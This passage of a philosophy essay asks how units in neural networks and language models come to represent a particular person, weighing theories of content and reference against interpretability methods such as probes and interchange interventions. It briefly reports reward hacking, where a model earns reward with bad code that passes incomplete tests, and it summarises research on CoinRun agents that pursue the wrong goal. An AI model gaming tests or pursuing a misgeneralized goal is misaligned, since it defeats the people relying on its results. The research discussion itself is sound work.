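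new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the size of the step, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. If the weight feeds into a unit with activation *a*, this rate is a product:

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*a* × ∂*a*/∂*w*

The term ∂*L*/∂*a* shows whether more activity in this unit on this example would have raised or lowered the loss. Training therefore strengthens or weakens a unit's responses according to their effects, as selection does. Unlike natural selection, it doesn't produce many variants and keep the best ones. Shea points out that Dretske's theory of learning doesn't require such a process, only some feedback that strengthens a response because of what the response achieved.

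Suppose a network learned to name people in photographs, and the actress unit's connections grew stronger because its activity led to correct names on pictures of the actress. If the impersonator never appeared in training, she played no part in strengthening those connections, so the unit's response to her is a mistake. This verdict depends on what actually happened in training, so it avoids Fodor's question about what would have happened if the impersonator had appeared. If she did appear, under her own name, training worked against the unit's response to her without eliminating it, and the response is still a mistake. It would be a mistake even if the unit came to respond more reliably to the impersonator than to the actress, which was a problem for the theory that a unit represents its most reliable cause.

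The verdict still depends on accurate labels, as it did with Dretske's learning period. If the training pictures of the impersonator had carried the actress's name, there would be a good case that the unit represents either woman. Neander's theory gives a different verdict in all these cases, because a network can detect who someone is only by how she looks. On this theory, the unit probably represents a certain kind of face, so it makes no error when it responds to an impersonator with that kind of face.

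Millikan offers another way for a state to represent a particular person. Human infants probably have an evolved mechanism for recognising individuals by their faces. When a baby uses it to learn her father's face, the resulting state has the function of tracking him, because the mechanism's function is to track whichever individuals the baby deals with. Shea accepts this example but notes that much learning is more general. Someone who learns the song of a loon, a kind of water bird, may have learned to recognise loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. If the learning mechanism's function is just to find patterns, that function doesn't determine which of these the person has learned to recognise. Gradient descent is at least as general, so a unit's function has to come from the particular task and examples used in training.

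### Whether training acts on a single unit

Training lowers the error of the whole network, and a network can name people perfectly even if none of its units corresponds to a person. It might combine units that respond to odd mixtures of things so that the unwanted parts cancel out. This is a reason to doubt that training pushes any single unit to respond to the actress alone.

In a simple case, two units determine the network's score for the name "the actress". Unit 1 fires for both the actress and her impersonator, and Unit 2 fires only for the impersonator. Each unit's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and the score is Unit 1's activation minus Unit 2's. The correct score is 1 for the actress and 0 for the impersonator.

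| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actress | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The impersonator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes no errors, so training changes neither unit. If Unit 1 stopped firing for the impersonator, the score for her picture would fall to −1, and the next training step would raise the unit's response to her again. Training therefore maintains this response, so it isn't a mistake, and "actress or impersonator" is the better account of what Unit 1 represents in this network.

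Training puts pressure on single units, but the pressure depends on what the other units do. To conclude that Unit 1 represents the actress, one needs to know how later parts of the network use it, as well as that the network was trained to recognise her. Researchers who have saved copies of the network from different stages of training can calculate ∂*L*/∂*a* for the unit on pictures of each woman. A consistent push against its response to the impersonator would be evidence that the response is an error. But the calculation shows only the effect of small changes at the stage tested, and it may be near zero at the end of training even if the push was strong earlier.

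Some responses may never have affected the loss during training. For example, a unit may respond to the actress's favourite hat because of its random starting weights, without the network ever using the response. On these theories, the response would be a side effect, like the noise of the heart, and would not contribute to the unit's content.

This doubt applies less to Shea's theory than to Millikan's or Neander's, because Shea's doesn't require selection to have acted on the unit itself. Training stabilises what the whole network does, and a unit's content depends on how it helps explain the network's success. If the network uses fifty units together to recognise the actress, the theory can assign the content to their joint pattern of activity. But a researcher has to understand how the network performs its task before saying what a unit in it represents.

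### Predicting text and getting facts right

Language models are first *pre-trained* to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what counts as success for such a model. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" then gives a false answer but predicts the text correctly, because most people would still write "Warsaw". In pre-training, a false continuation increases the loss only if it is also unlikely.

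Later training can change this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people say which of two answers they prefer, often judging them on honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams argues that this process favours accurate answers partly because they are accurate. So although pre-training alone gives a model the task of producing probable text, this further training can give it the task of getting facts right.

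This seems right to the extent that the judges know the facts. If they confidently prefer the answer "Warsaw" after the capital has moved, their feedback strengthens the false answer just as pre-training does. The feedback depends on the truth only through the judges' beliefs. The link to truth is more direct when a program checks the model's answers, for example by running code the model has written. But the model can still earn the reward with bad code if the program's tests are incomplete.

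If a model goes through several stages of training, the functions of its units may change. A unit that first helped to predict articles about the actress might later help to answer questions about her correctly. According to theories that tie function to recent selection, the unit can acquire this new function. If the later training never involved her, it did not select for or against the unit's responses to her, so the function from pre-training is the only candidate. Two units in the same model could therefore have functions from different stages.

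What the whole model's task is doesn't settle what its parts represent. Williams points out that a purely pre-trained model might use accurate information about geography as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capital and then change the answer. Or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. His theory concerns *structural correspondence*, in which relations between internal states mirror relations between things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. He suggests a way to find out which correspondence the model uses:

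1. Choose cases where the facts and the common word pairings differ. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra.
2. Adjust the activations in one layer so that they match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely.
3. Separately, adjust them to match the word pairings more closely.
4. Compare which change makes the model more successful at its task. Success means probable text for a purely pre-trained model and accurate answers for one that human feedback has trained to give them.

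Chen and colleagues did part of this in a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses. When they shifted two models' activations away from those that a probe associated with a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activations the other way helped only a little. But both models had only been pre-trained, so by Williams's argument the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also did not compare the effect with the effect of changing the word pairings.

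Wu (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, arguing that teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents only once a system already uses its states as representations, and don't explain how any system first comes to do so. Dretske's learning period, for instance, requires a system already organised so that a state can acquire the function of indicating something. Wu also requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. This requirement is hard for a language model to meet, because the training program calculates the errors and no longer runs when people use the model.

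Shea would probably reject the requirement, because on his theory past feedback is enough to make an outcome a success or a failure. Wu's argument also doesn't settle which of two contents a state has, if it has any, which Wu treats as a separate question. Even so, saying that a language model "represents" the actress in Wu's sense claims more than saying that training gave one of its units a function.

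### When the entity and its correlate always go together

Selection is least informative when an entity and its correlate always occur together. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents, networks that choose actions, to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

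These agents are old and small by current standards, but the reason for their failure is general. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points. One agent goes to the coin, and another runs to the end and gets the coin only if it happens to touch it on the way. If the coin is away from the end in a fraction *q* of the training levels, and the second agent happens to touch it in half of those, their average rewards are

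- 10 for the agent that goes to the coin, and
- 10 × (1 − *q*/2) for the agent that runs to the end.

Both agents earn 10 when *q* is zero, so the reward doesn't favour either. When *q* is 2%, the second agent earns 9.9, so the reward slightly favours the first. In the 2022 experiments, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agents more likely to pursue it.

Suppose researchers find a unit in one of the original agents that fires when the end of the level comes into view and makes the agent run towards it. They label it the "coin" unit because the coin was at the end of every training level. In a new level with the coin halfway along, the unit does not fire at the coin but still fires at the end.

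| Theory | What the unit represents | Its firing at the end, with no coin there |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1988) | The coin, since indicating the coin explains why the reward strengthened the response | Mistaken |
| Millikan | The coin, since running there succeeded only because the coin was there | Mistaken |
| Shea | The coin, since its correlation with the coin most directly explains the agent's success | Mistaken |
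| Neander | The look of the end wall, since that is what training made the unit respond to | Correct |

Dretske, Millikan and Shea agree because the coin, not the wall, caused the reward. In a similar example from Shea, a frog's brain state responds to patches of light on the ground where prey will soon land. On his theory, the state represents the prey even though the prey doesn't cause it. So selection can, in a sense, separate two things that always occur together, provided only one of them caused the success.

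But this difference does not change the network. A second version of the game could give the reward for reaching the end wall at the spot where the coin lies. As long as the coin never moves, both versions produce the same images and the same rewards at the same moments. With the same starting weights and random choices, training produces identical agents. Yet on those three theories, the unit represents the coin in one agent and the wall in the other, and someone could tell which only by reading the game's code.

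The content "coin" is also a poor guide to what the unit and the agent will do. Someone who believed the label would wrongly expect the unit to fire when the coin appears halfway along the level, and the agent to stop for it. The agent behaves more like a kimu walking towards a red flag. The theories don't imply that such predictions will succeed, since a state can have a function that it performs badly or can no longer perform. Neander's content predicts better because it depends on what the unit responds to.

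If the actress and her name had always appeared together in training, a unit could be in the same position. Researchers might learn from the training code that the reward depended on identifying the actress, but the unit might respond only to her name. To check, they would have to show the network one without the other.

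## The person, the name, or anyone who fits the description

Suppose a unit passes that check and fires for the actress whether or not her name appears. That still doesn't show that it represents *her*. To represent her, its content must be about a person in the world, not just pixels or words, and about that one person rather than anyone who fits her description.

### How far back the content lies

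A language model never meets the actress. In a simple case, she affects its units in the following steps:

1. The actress appears in a play.
2. A critic sees it and writes a review that mentions her by name.
3. A program splits the review into words and parts of words, called *tokens*, and gives each one a number.
4. The network computes with those numbers, and the unit fires.

The tokens, the name, the review and the actress all cause the unit to fire. Philosophers call the nearer causes *proximal* and the more distant ones *distal*. The problem of distal content is to explain how a unit can represent a distant cause rather than one of the nearer causes through which it acts.

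Some inputs separate these candidates. A unit for the name should fire when a text mentions another woman with the same name. A unit for the actress should not, but it should fire on a review that refers to her only as "the star of last night's play". But no input separates the actress from *text about the actress*, because every input to a language model is text. Even a review of a play that never took place is still about her, so the unit should fire on either reading.

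When a distant cause produces a mental state through only one kind of nearer cause, Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence implies that the state represents the nearer cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which dogs affect a mental state only through a single kind of image on the retina. If dogs began to look different, they would stop causing the state, but the old image would still cause it. If the image stopped causing the state, dogs would stop too. The effect of dogs therefore depends on the effect of the image but not the reverse, so on this theory the state represents the image.

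People are usually recognisable in more than one way, and in 1986 Dretske based an argument for distal content on this kind of fact. If a unit responds to the actress's face, her voice and an account of her career, no single proximal cause is present every time it fires, but the causes all come from her.

A small calculation shows how much the extra routes add. Suppose that half of a set of texts concern the actress, and that there are three cues: her name, her best-known film and her husband. Each cue appears in 80% of the texts about her and 10% of the others, independently of the other cues. The unit fires when a text contains at least two of them. For a text about the actress, the probability of this is

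0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

and for any other text it is 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028.

| Condition | Unit fires when the condition holds | Unit fires when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The text concerns the actress | 90% | 3% |
| The text contains her name | 87% | 12% |
| The text contains at least two of the three cues | 100% | 0% |

The unit follows the actress more closely than her name or either of the other cues. But it follows the combination of cues perfectly, so the extra routes rule out any single cue as what the unit represents, but not the whole list.

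Dretske answered that a creature that can learn has no fixed list. If the unit later responds to a new nickname, the list has changed even though the actress is the same. Most networks stop learning after training, but a language model can still pick up a new nickname from a prompt. Someone could add "any expression that the text introduces for her" to the list, but that description already mentions her.

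The Halle Berry cell responded to photographs, a drawing and her printed name, so this argument supports the view that it represents Berry rather than any one image or word. The argument is weaker for a text-only model. Different wordings can activate a unit in such a model, but they are all text, so the unit could represent either the actress or text about her.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives this convergence a larger role. Rhee accepts that a single link between a word and a thing explains some cases of reference, especially proper names, but finds this picture too simple in general. Rhee instead treats reference as a "profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences and uses that lead to the same thing by different routes. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The name reaches the model as a series of tokens,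 none of which names the bridge, and amplifying the feature makes the model bring up the bridge in many contexts. This is good evidence that the feature concerns more than the separate words, but weaker evidence that it represents the bridge rather than writing about the bridge, because amplifying a feature for either would produce the same output.

### Whether a text-only model can reach the person

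The best-known argument that a system trained only on text can't refer to things in the world is a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to believe that its signal for "coconut" is about coconuts.

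Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think this intuition is misleading. The problem is how a network's vectors, or lists of numbers, could be about anything outside the network, and they think giving the network pictures would not solve it. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect the word "coconut" with sights and movements, but these connections would only link some of its internal states to others. Like a language model, it would have only records of people's encounters with the world.

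On some theories of representation, a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection, and a history of learning or selection has given the system a function that involves the thing. Testimony can provide the causal connection. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can think about it because their information comes, through others, from someone who has. A language model is a further link in the same kind of causal chain.

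Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training from human feedback to supply the function, since it rewards true answers as far as the judges can recognise them. They also suggest, more cautiously, that a prompt can supply a temporary function. If a prompt lists several colours with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another colour, facts about colour determine whether the answer is right.

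Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that a connection to things in the world is the grounding that matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Williams points to a difficulty with the causal connection. People constantly write about absent, past or imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This seems less serious for the actress unit, which would need to register that she is the person under discussion, whether or not she is nearby.

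Williams mainly examines existing theories based on structural correspondence, which face a different difficulty. In some language models, the states for colour words are arranged rather like the colours themselves, but this arrangement may be only a by-product of how people use the words.

A correspondence matters only if later processing is sensitive to the relations between states. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model adds in certain layers when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the model often produced or favoured the right capital, although in 37% of cases the vector had no effect. So the model probably uses a relation between its states, but this could be a relation between the names of countries and capitals.

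Structure helps even less with individuals. If two actresses had exactly parallel careers, with the same relations to their co-stars, films and husbands, a structure that mirrored one would mirror the other equally well.

### Whether the model's words refer

Another defence of text-only models starts from their words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke, who has just read this sentence and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it as a text message. The ants' tracks are not about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

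Luke's beliefs can't explain this, since his only substantial one fits Gödel. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, he refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. The uses of the name in a language model's training text also go back to him. Isolation from the world need not prevent reference. They describe a man who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen, and most people would accept that he can write about Peano. They leave open whether a language model belongs to the community that uses the name.

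Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that taking over a name requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person no longer uses the name for the emperor, although they learned it from people who did. They argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of the right kind. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment.

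Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, start with the same vector for a word in every context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that they then represent the word differently depending on its context. This shows that a model can separate two meanings of the same word, but not that it intends either of them.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that the missing intentions don't matter. He assumes that language models have no mental states like ours, but argues that names in their output still inherit reference from the training data. Mitchell Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's uses of names don't belong to the chain of human uses, but that its output can have a derivative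 kind of meaning.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take a more radical approach in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. They agree that what an AI system's names refer to depends on how the system is connected to the world. But they think the usual theories are biased towards human speakers, and that we should look for a more general relation that can also determine reference in machines. Suppose a bank's program keeps a file of payments under the name "Lucie". On this approach, the name could refer to the woman whose payments are in the file, even if the program doesn't intend to follow anyone's usage.

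These arguments about words don't apply directly to units. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, but no part of the page represents him in the thick sense. Similarly, a model's output could refer to Peano because of the public history of his name, even if the unit that helped produce the name responded only to its spelling. To show that the unit itself represents him, we still need to explain how it is connected to him and what the network uses it for.

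### Fitting a description and being the source

Luke's message is also evidence against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description its user has in mind. Kripke used examples like this in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. The corresponding theory for units is that a unit represents whoever best fits the inputs that activate it. Researchers rely on something like this theory when they label a feature from its strongest activations.

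Dennis Stampe's example of a photograph of one identical twin suggests an alternative. The photograph is of the twin who sat for it, even if it is a poor likeness. If the same applies to units, a unit that formed in response to photographs of one twin represents her, even if it responds to her sister in exactly the same way. Researchers could not discover this by testing the unit and would have to find out who sat for the photographs.

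Kripke proposed that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers leading back to when someone gave the person that name. Each speaker has to intend to use the name as the previous one did. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Gareth Evans objected that a name's reference can change even when everyone intends to follow earlier usage. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island, and later speakers followed him.

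Evans's own view was, roughly, that people use a name to refer to the *dominant source* of the information they associate with it. The source is the person the information comes from, whether or not it is true of them. Dominance depends on more than quantity, because information that covers most of someone's life can outweigh a lot of detail about one part of it.

Ruth Millikan, whose theory of function bases content on past success, treats a concept of an individual as an ability to recognise that individual again in different ways. This lets a thinker apply what they learned about the individual on one occasion to later ones. The concept is about whoever the ability developed to track. It is *equivocal* if it merges two people, and it may turn out to track nobody.

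These theories agree in easy cases. They come apart, or leave something out, when a unit treats two things alike:

| What the unit treats alike | Best fit | Causal origin (Stampe, Kripke) | Dominant source (Evans) | Ability to recognise (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men called Michael Jordan | Whoever fits more of the facts, or nobody | Each man on different occasions | The more written-about man | Both, if both shaped the ability |
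| "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" | Orwell | Orwell | Orwell | Orwell |
| The actress and an impersonator whose acts are in her record | Whoever fits more of the record | The actress for her name, but either woman for a photograph | Usually the actress | The actress, or both |
| Santa Claus and men dressed as him | Nobody, or anyone in the costume | Nobody, or a historical saint | Nobody | Nobody |

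Michael Jordan the basketball player shares his name with a well-known machine learning researcher. A unit that fires for both might represent only the name, with later units using the context to tell the men apart. The model would then be making no mistake. Rhee notes that language models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

But suppose the model does confuse them and credits the player with papers on statistics. Nobody both wrote those papers and won six NBA championships, so a strict description theory implies that the unit represents nobody. On Kripke's theory, each sentence in the training data belongs to a chain that leads to one man or the other, but the unit is connected to both chains and nothing selects between them. On Stampe's model, each activation is about whichever man the text came from, so the unit can't misidentify anyone, just as a photograph can't be of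 the wrong person. On Evans's theory, the unit represents the player because far more of the information comes from him, and its response to the researcher is a mistake.

**One person with two names.** George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair. On all four accounts, a unit that responds to both names in the same way represents the man. The choice between accounts matters more if a network has separate, unconnected units for the two names. On the causal theories, both units represent Orwell, although the model might output that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and that Blair didn't.

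The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that someone can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. So if a unit responds to one of a person's names but fails to respond to a second, that does not prove it represents only the first name. The same is true of the many cells in patients' brains that responded to a person's photograph but not to their written name. Experiments with aliases can show how widely a unit responds, but one that responds narrowly may still represent the person.

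Suppose the impersonator secretly took the actress's place for one year of a 40-year career. A scandal that year drew so much coverage that 60% of all the articles about "the actress" describe what the impersonator did. If the unit represents whoever fits most of what the articles report, it represents the impersonator. If it gets its content from the name, it represents the actress, because the name is hers. Photographs from that year show the impersonator, even if their captions name the actress.

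Evans discussed an impostor who takes Napoleon's place in 1814. Historians who didn't know about the switch would have some false beliefs about Napoleon. But if it had happened much earlier, before Napoleon was famous, they would be thinking of the impostor. By this standard, the actress's other 39 years should outweigh the articles about the scandal.

This is less clearly true of a network. Training adjusts the connections in response to each article, whichever year it describes, so the impersonator is the source of 60% of those adjustments. To apply Evans's theory to a unit, we have to decide whether to count articles or years, and the two counts give different answers about which woman the unit represents. Millikan's theory suggests that the unit is equivocal if the training depended on both women and never required the network to tell them apart.

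Nobody fits the description of Santa Claus as a man who lives at the North Pole and delivers presents by reindeer. A description theory handles this fairly well, since a description can be meaningful even if nobody fits it. But if a rough fit is enough, any man with a white beard and a red suit might count as Santa Claus.

The causal theories have more trouble, because Santa can't have caused anything. Kripke noted that the causal chain behind the name may go back to a real saint, but that children who talk about Santa are probably not talking about him. Evans's theory can explain why, since almost nothing in the modern story comes from the saint. On Millikan's theory, there is nobody for the unit to track. Both theories explain why the unit represents no real person, but not why it differs from a unit for Spider-Man, who doesn't exist either.

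The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers solving this by building such contents out of simpler ones. "Unicorn" could combine "horse" and "horn", both of which have real causes. A Santa unit could similarly combine a beard, a red suit and reindeer. But that combination is a description, so on this solution some units represent individuals by their causal origin and others by a description.

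A text-only model learns about both Santa and Obama from what people write. Even if the Santa unit represents only a character in stories, the argument from testimony gives a reason to think the Obama unit represents more than a figure in news reports. The reports about Obama go back to people who met him, while the stories about Santa go back to people who made them up. This difference is in the history of the texts, and someone who examined only the network would not find it.

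## Testing what a unit represents by intervening on it

Researchers can change a network's activations and observe how its output changes. Suppose a unit fires whenever a particular actress comes up. Suppressing the unit should make the network's answers about her worse if the network relies on it to identify her, but should leave them unchanged if the unit merely fires alongside whatever does identify her.

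### A test for each of Harding's criteria

Harding turns each of her three criteria for representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) into a test. In the example here, a network names people in photographs, and the property is whether a photograph shows the actress.

To test for information, researchers train a probe to detect the actress. Its average loss on new pictures, measured in bits, is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. This gives a lower limit:

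mutual information ≥ uncertainty beforehand − the probe's loss

If half the pictures show the actress, the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether she is in the picture.

Researchers test whether a network uses information about whether a picture shows the actress with what Harding calls an *ablate* intervention. They change the activations so that probes for the actress become less confident, while probes for other properties, such as the lighting or the hairstyle, predict the same as before. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so the change should affect every actress probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. If the network's answers then get worse in the expected way, it uses the information.

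The last condition matters because almost any damage makes a network worse at something. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If researchers remove the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the researchers have interfered with something else, perhaps the information about tense.

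Researchers test for misrepresentation with a *correct* intervention. A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions about one property towards a chosen value and leaves other properties alone, and a *correct* intervention is the special case where that value is the true one. In Harding's toy example, BERT classifies a grammatical sentence as ungrammatical, supposedly because its activations represent the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would shift the activations towards "noun". If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word.

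This test can distinguish two networks whose units respond identically. In both, Unit 1 fires for the actress and for her impersonator. One network uses Unit 1's activation as its score for the name "the actress". The other, the earlier two-unit example, subtracts the activation of Unit 2, which fires only for the impersonator, from that of Unit 1. The table gives the scores for a picture of the impersonator, for which the correct score is 0.

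| How the network calculates the score | Normal score | Score with Unit 1 switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| Unit 1 − Unit 2 | 0 (right) | −1 (wrong) |

Switching Unit 1 off corrects the answer in the network where it works alone, so its response to the impersonator misrepresented who was there. In the network that also uses Unit 2, switching Unit 1 off makes a correct answer wrong, which supports the earlier conclusion that Unit 1 represents "actress or impersonator" in that network.

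The test's result depends on which answers count as correct. Harding stipulates the task and treats representation as relative to it, so the result would be different if the task were to find anyone who could play the actress in a film.

In practice, nobody can hold every other property fixed. Researchers have to list the properties they want to control, and some of these may be almost inseparable from the one they want to change. One popular method trains a simple probe, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats this until no such probe succeeds. This process may also remove information about other properties that share those directions. Another method copies in the activations from a different input, but this assumes the network represented the other input correctly. Interventions in early layers are especially hard to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the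 change or produce strange outputs when given activations they would never normally receive.

When two properties usually occur together, Harding suggests testing the network on inputs that have only one of them. If researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, she allows that it may be indeterminate which property the network represents. She also acknowledges that her criteria do little to explain what makes a representation's content determinate. They are better for showing that a network uses something related to the actress than for showing that it uses her identity rather than her face.

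### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists when circumstances change slightly.

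Harding included misrepresentation partly because correct representations are supposed to explain success and incorrect ones are supposed to explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Someone who drives only on highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. So the accuracy of a representation doesn't explain success or failure without an account of how the system uses it.

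That seems right, but it doesn't show that something could be a representation if it couldn't be wrong. Every map in these examples could be wrong, and one of them is mostly wrong. Yetman's other example is knowledge, since nobody can know something false. But a person who knows that a shop is open is in a state that would have been a false belief if the shop had closed early.

Without the criterion, it is also harder to say what a unit represents. The actress unit in the earlier example carries information about the actress, "the actress or her impersonator" and a type of face. It could help produce robust behaviour related to all three, so Yetman's conditions could count it as representing all three. The four conditions may be enough for Yetman's main purpose, which is to argue against the view that language models only look up memorised responses. Yetman deliberately leaves open what the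 models represent.

Yetman also objects to making representation relative to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city, not just one trip. Similarly, if a unit represents the actress, it should help explain how the network answers questions about her name, her films and her spouse. This is a good reason to test a unit with many questions about the same person.

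### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole explanation at once, rather than one property at a time as Harding's tests do. Researchers write a simple algorithm that the network might be following, match each step to some part of the network, and check whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle from research on animals and children. The input consists of two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A small circuit can solve the puzzle in three steps:

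1. *B*₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't.
2. *B*₂ is 1 if the faces match and 0 if they don't.
3. The answer is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

The paper also describes a small neural network that implements this circuit. If *x*₃ and *x*₄ are numbers that stand for the two expressions, one pair of neurons computes

max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

When the faces match, both neurons are at 0. When they don't, one neuron is positive. The pair therefore corresponds to *B*₂, which is 1 when the two activations are equal. Researchers can test this by moving activations from one run of the network to another:

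1. They show the network two matching shapes, a smile (1) and a frown (0). The pair's activations are 1 and 0, and the answer is "no".
2. They show it two smiles and record the pair's activations, which are 0 and 0.
3. They show it the original input again, but replace the pair's activations with 0 and 0.
4. If someone sets *B*₂ to 1 in the circuit, its answer changes to "yes", so the network's answer should change too.

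This is an *interchange intervention*. If the network agrees with the circuit on all such swaps, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. The pair also meets Harding's criteria for representing that the faces match, because it carries that information, the network uses it, and setting the pair to "different" when the input shows two smiles would make it misrepresent the faces.

Variables rarely match neurons this neatly in trained networks. In earlier work on a network that had learned the puzzle, Geiger's team could not match any set of neurons to *B*₂. They found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means looking at directions in that space instead of single neurons.

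A trained network may also follow the circuit imperfectly. Suppose it treats one particular pair of different faces as the same and gives the wrong answer. Whether it misrepresents those faces depends on which circuit we use to interpret it. It does under the original circuit, but a second circuit, in which *B*₂ is 1 for matching faces and also for that one pair, fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake about the faces. Choosing between these two algorithms raises the disjunction problem again.

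Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some abstractions over others that fit better. They suggest two possible reasons: a simpler algorithm may predict more, or the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. Simplicity is a good reason to ignore one strange pair of faces. It is a weaker reason to ignore the impersonator, because "one rate for either woman" was a simple summary that fitted the actress unit's responses well.

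### When any network implements any algorithm

The search for a match can also be too permissive. The definition of causal abstraction allows mappings between network and algorithm that are much more complicated than a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that setting the activations in any layer can produce any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

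Roughly, this is possible because the mapping can recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that make the network give the desired answer. The swaps then succeed even if the network never carried out the algorithm's steps.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. They had language models read that two people found something and that one gave it to the other, and then name the person who received it. They measured how often a model's answer after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the agreement reached 100% even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a linear mapping, it came close to 100% only in the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, once it was fully trained.

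So a successful match is much better evidence when the mapping is simple. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple it should be, since networks may encode some things non-linearly. Even with a non-linear mapping, a match isn't always easy to find. For one algorithm in another task, theirs scored only about 50%, probably because it was still too small.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the mapping is strange, but they deny that every such match explains much. If the circuit describes how a child solves the puzzle with faces, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. Likewise, a good match between a network and an algorithm should help predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to find the match. An arbitrary mapping gives no reason to expect this.

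Researchers could apply the same standard to the actress unit by choosing it using ordinary photographs and then testing it on a wax figure, a cartoon and a captioned picture of the impersonator. The triviality result is less of a concern if the unit is a single neuron, because a mapping to one neuron can do little of the computation itself. But a large model has so many neurons that researchers who search through them all could still find one that fits by chance.

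### How to find an "entity cell"

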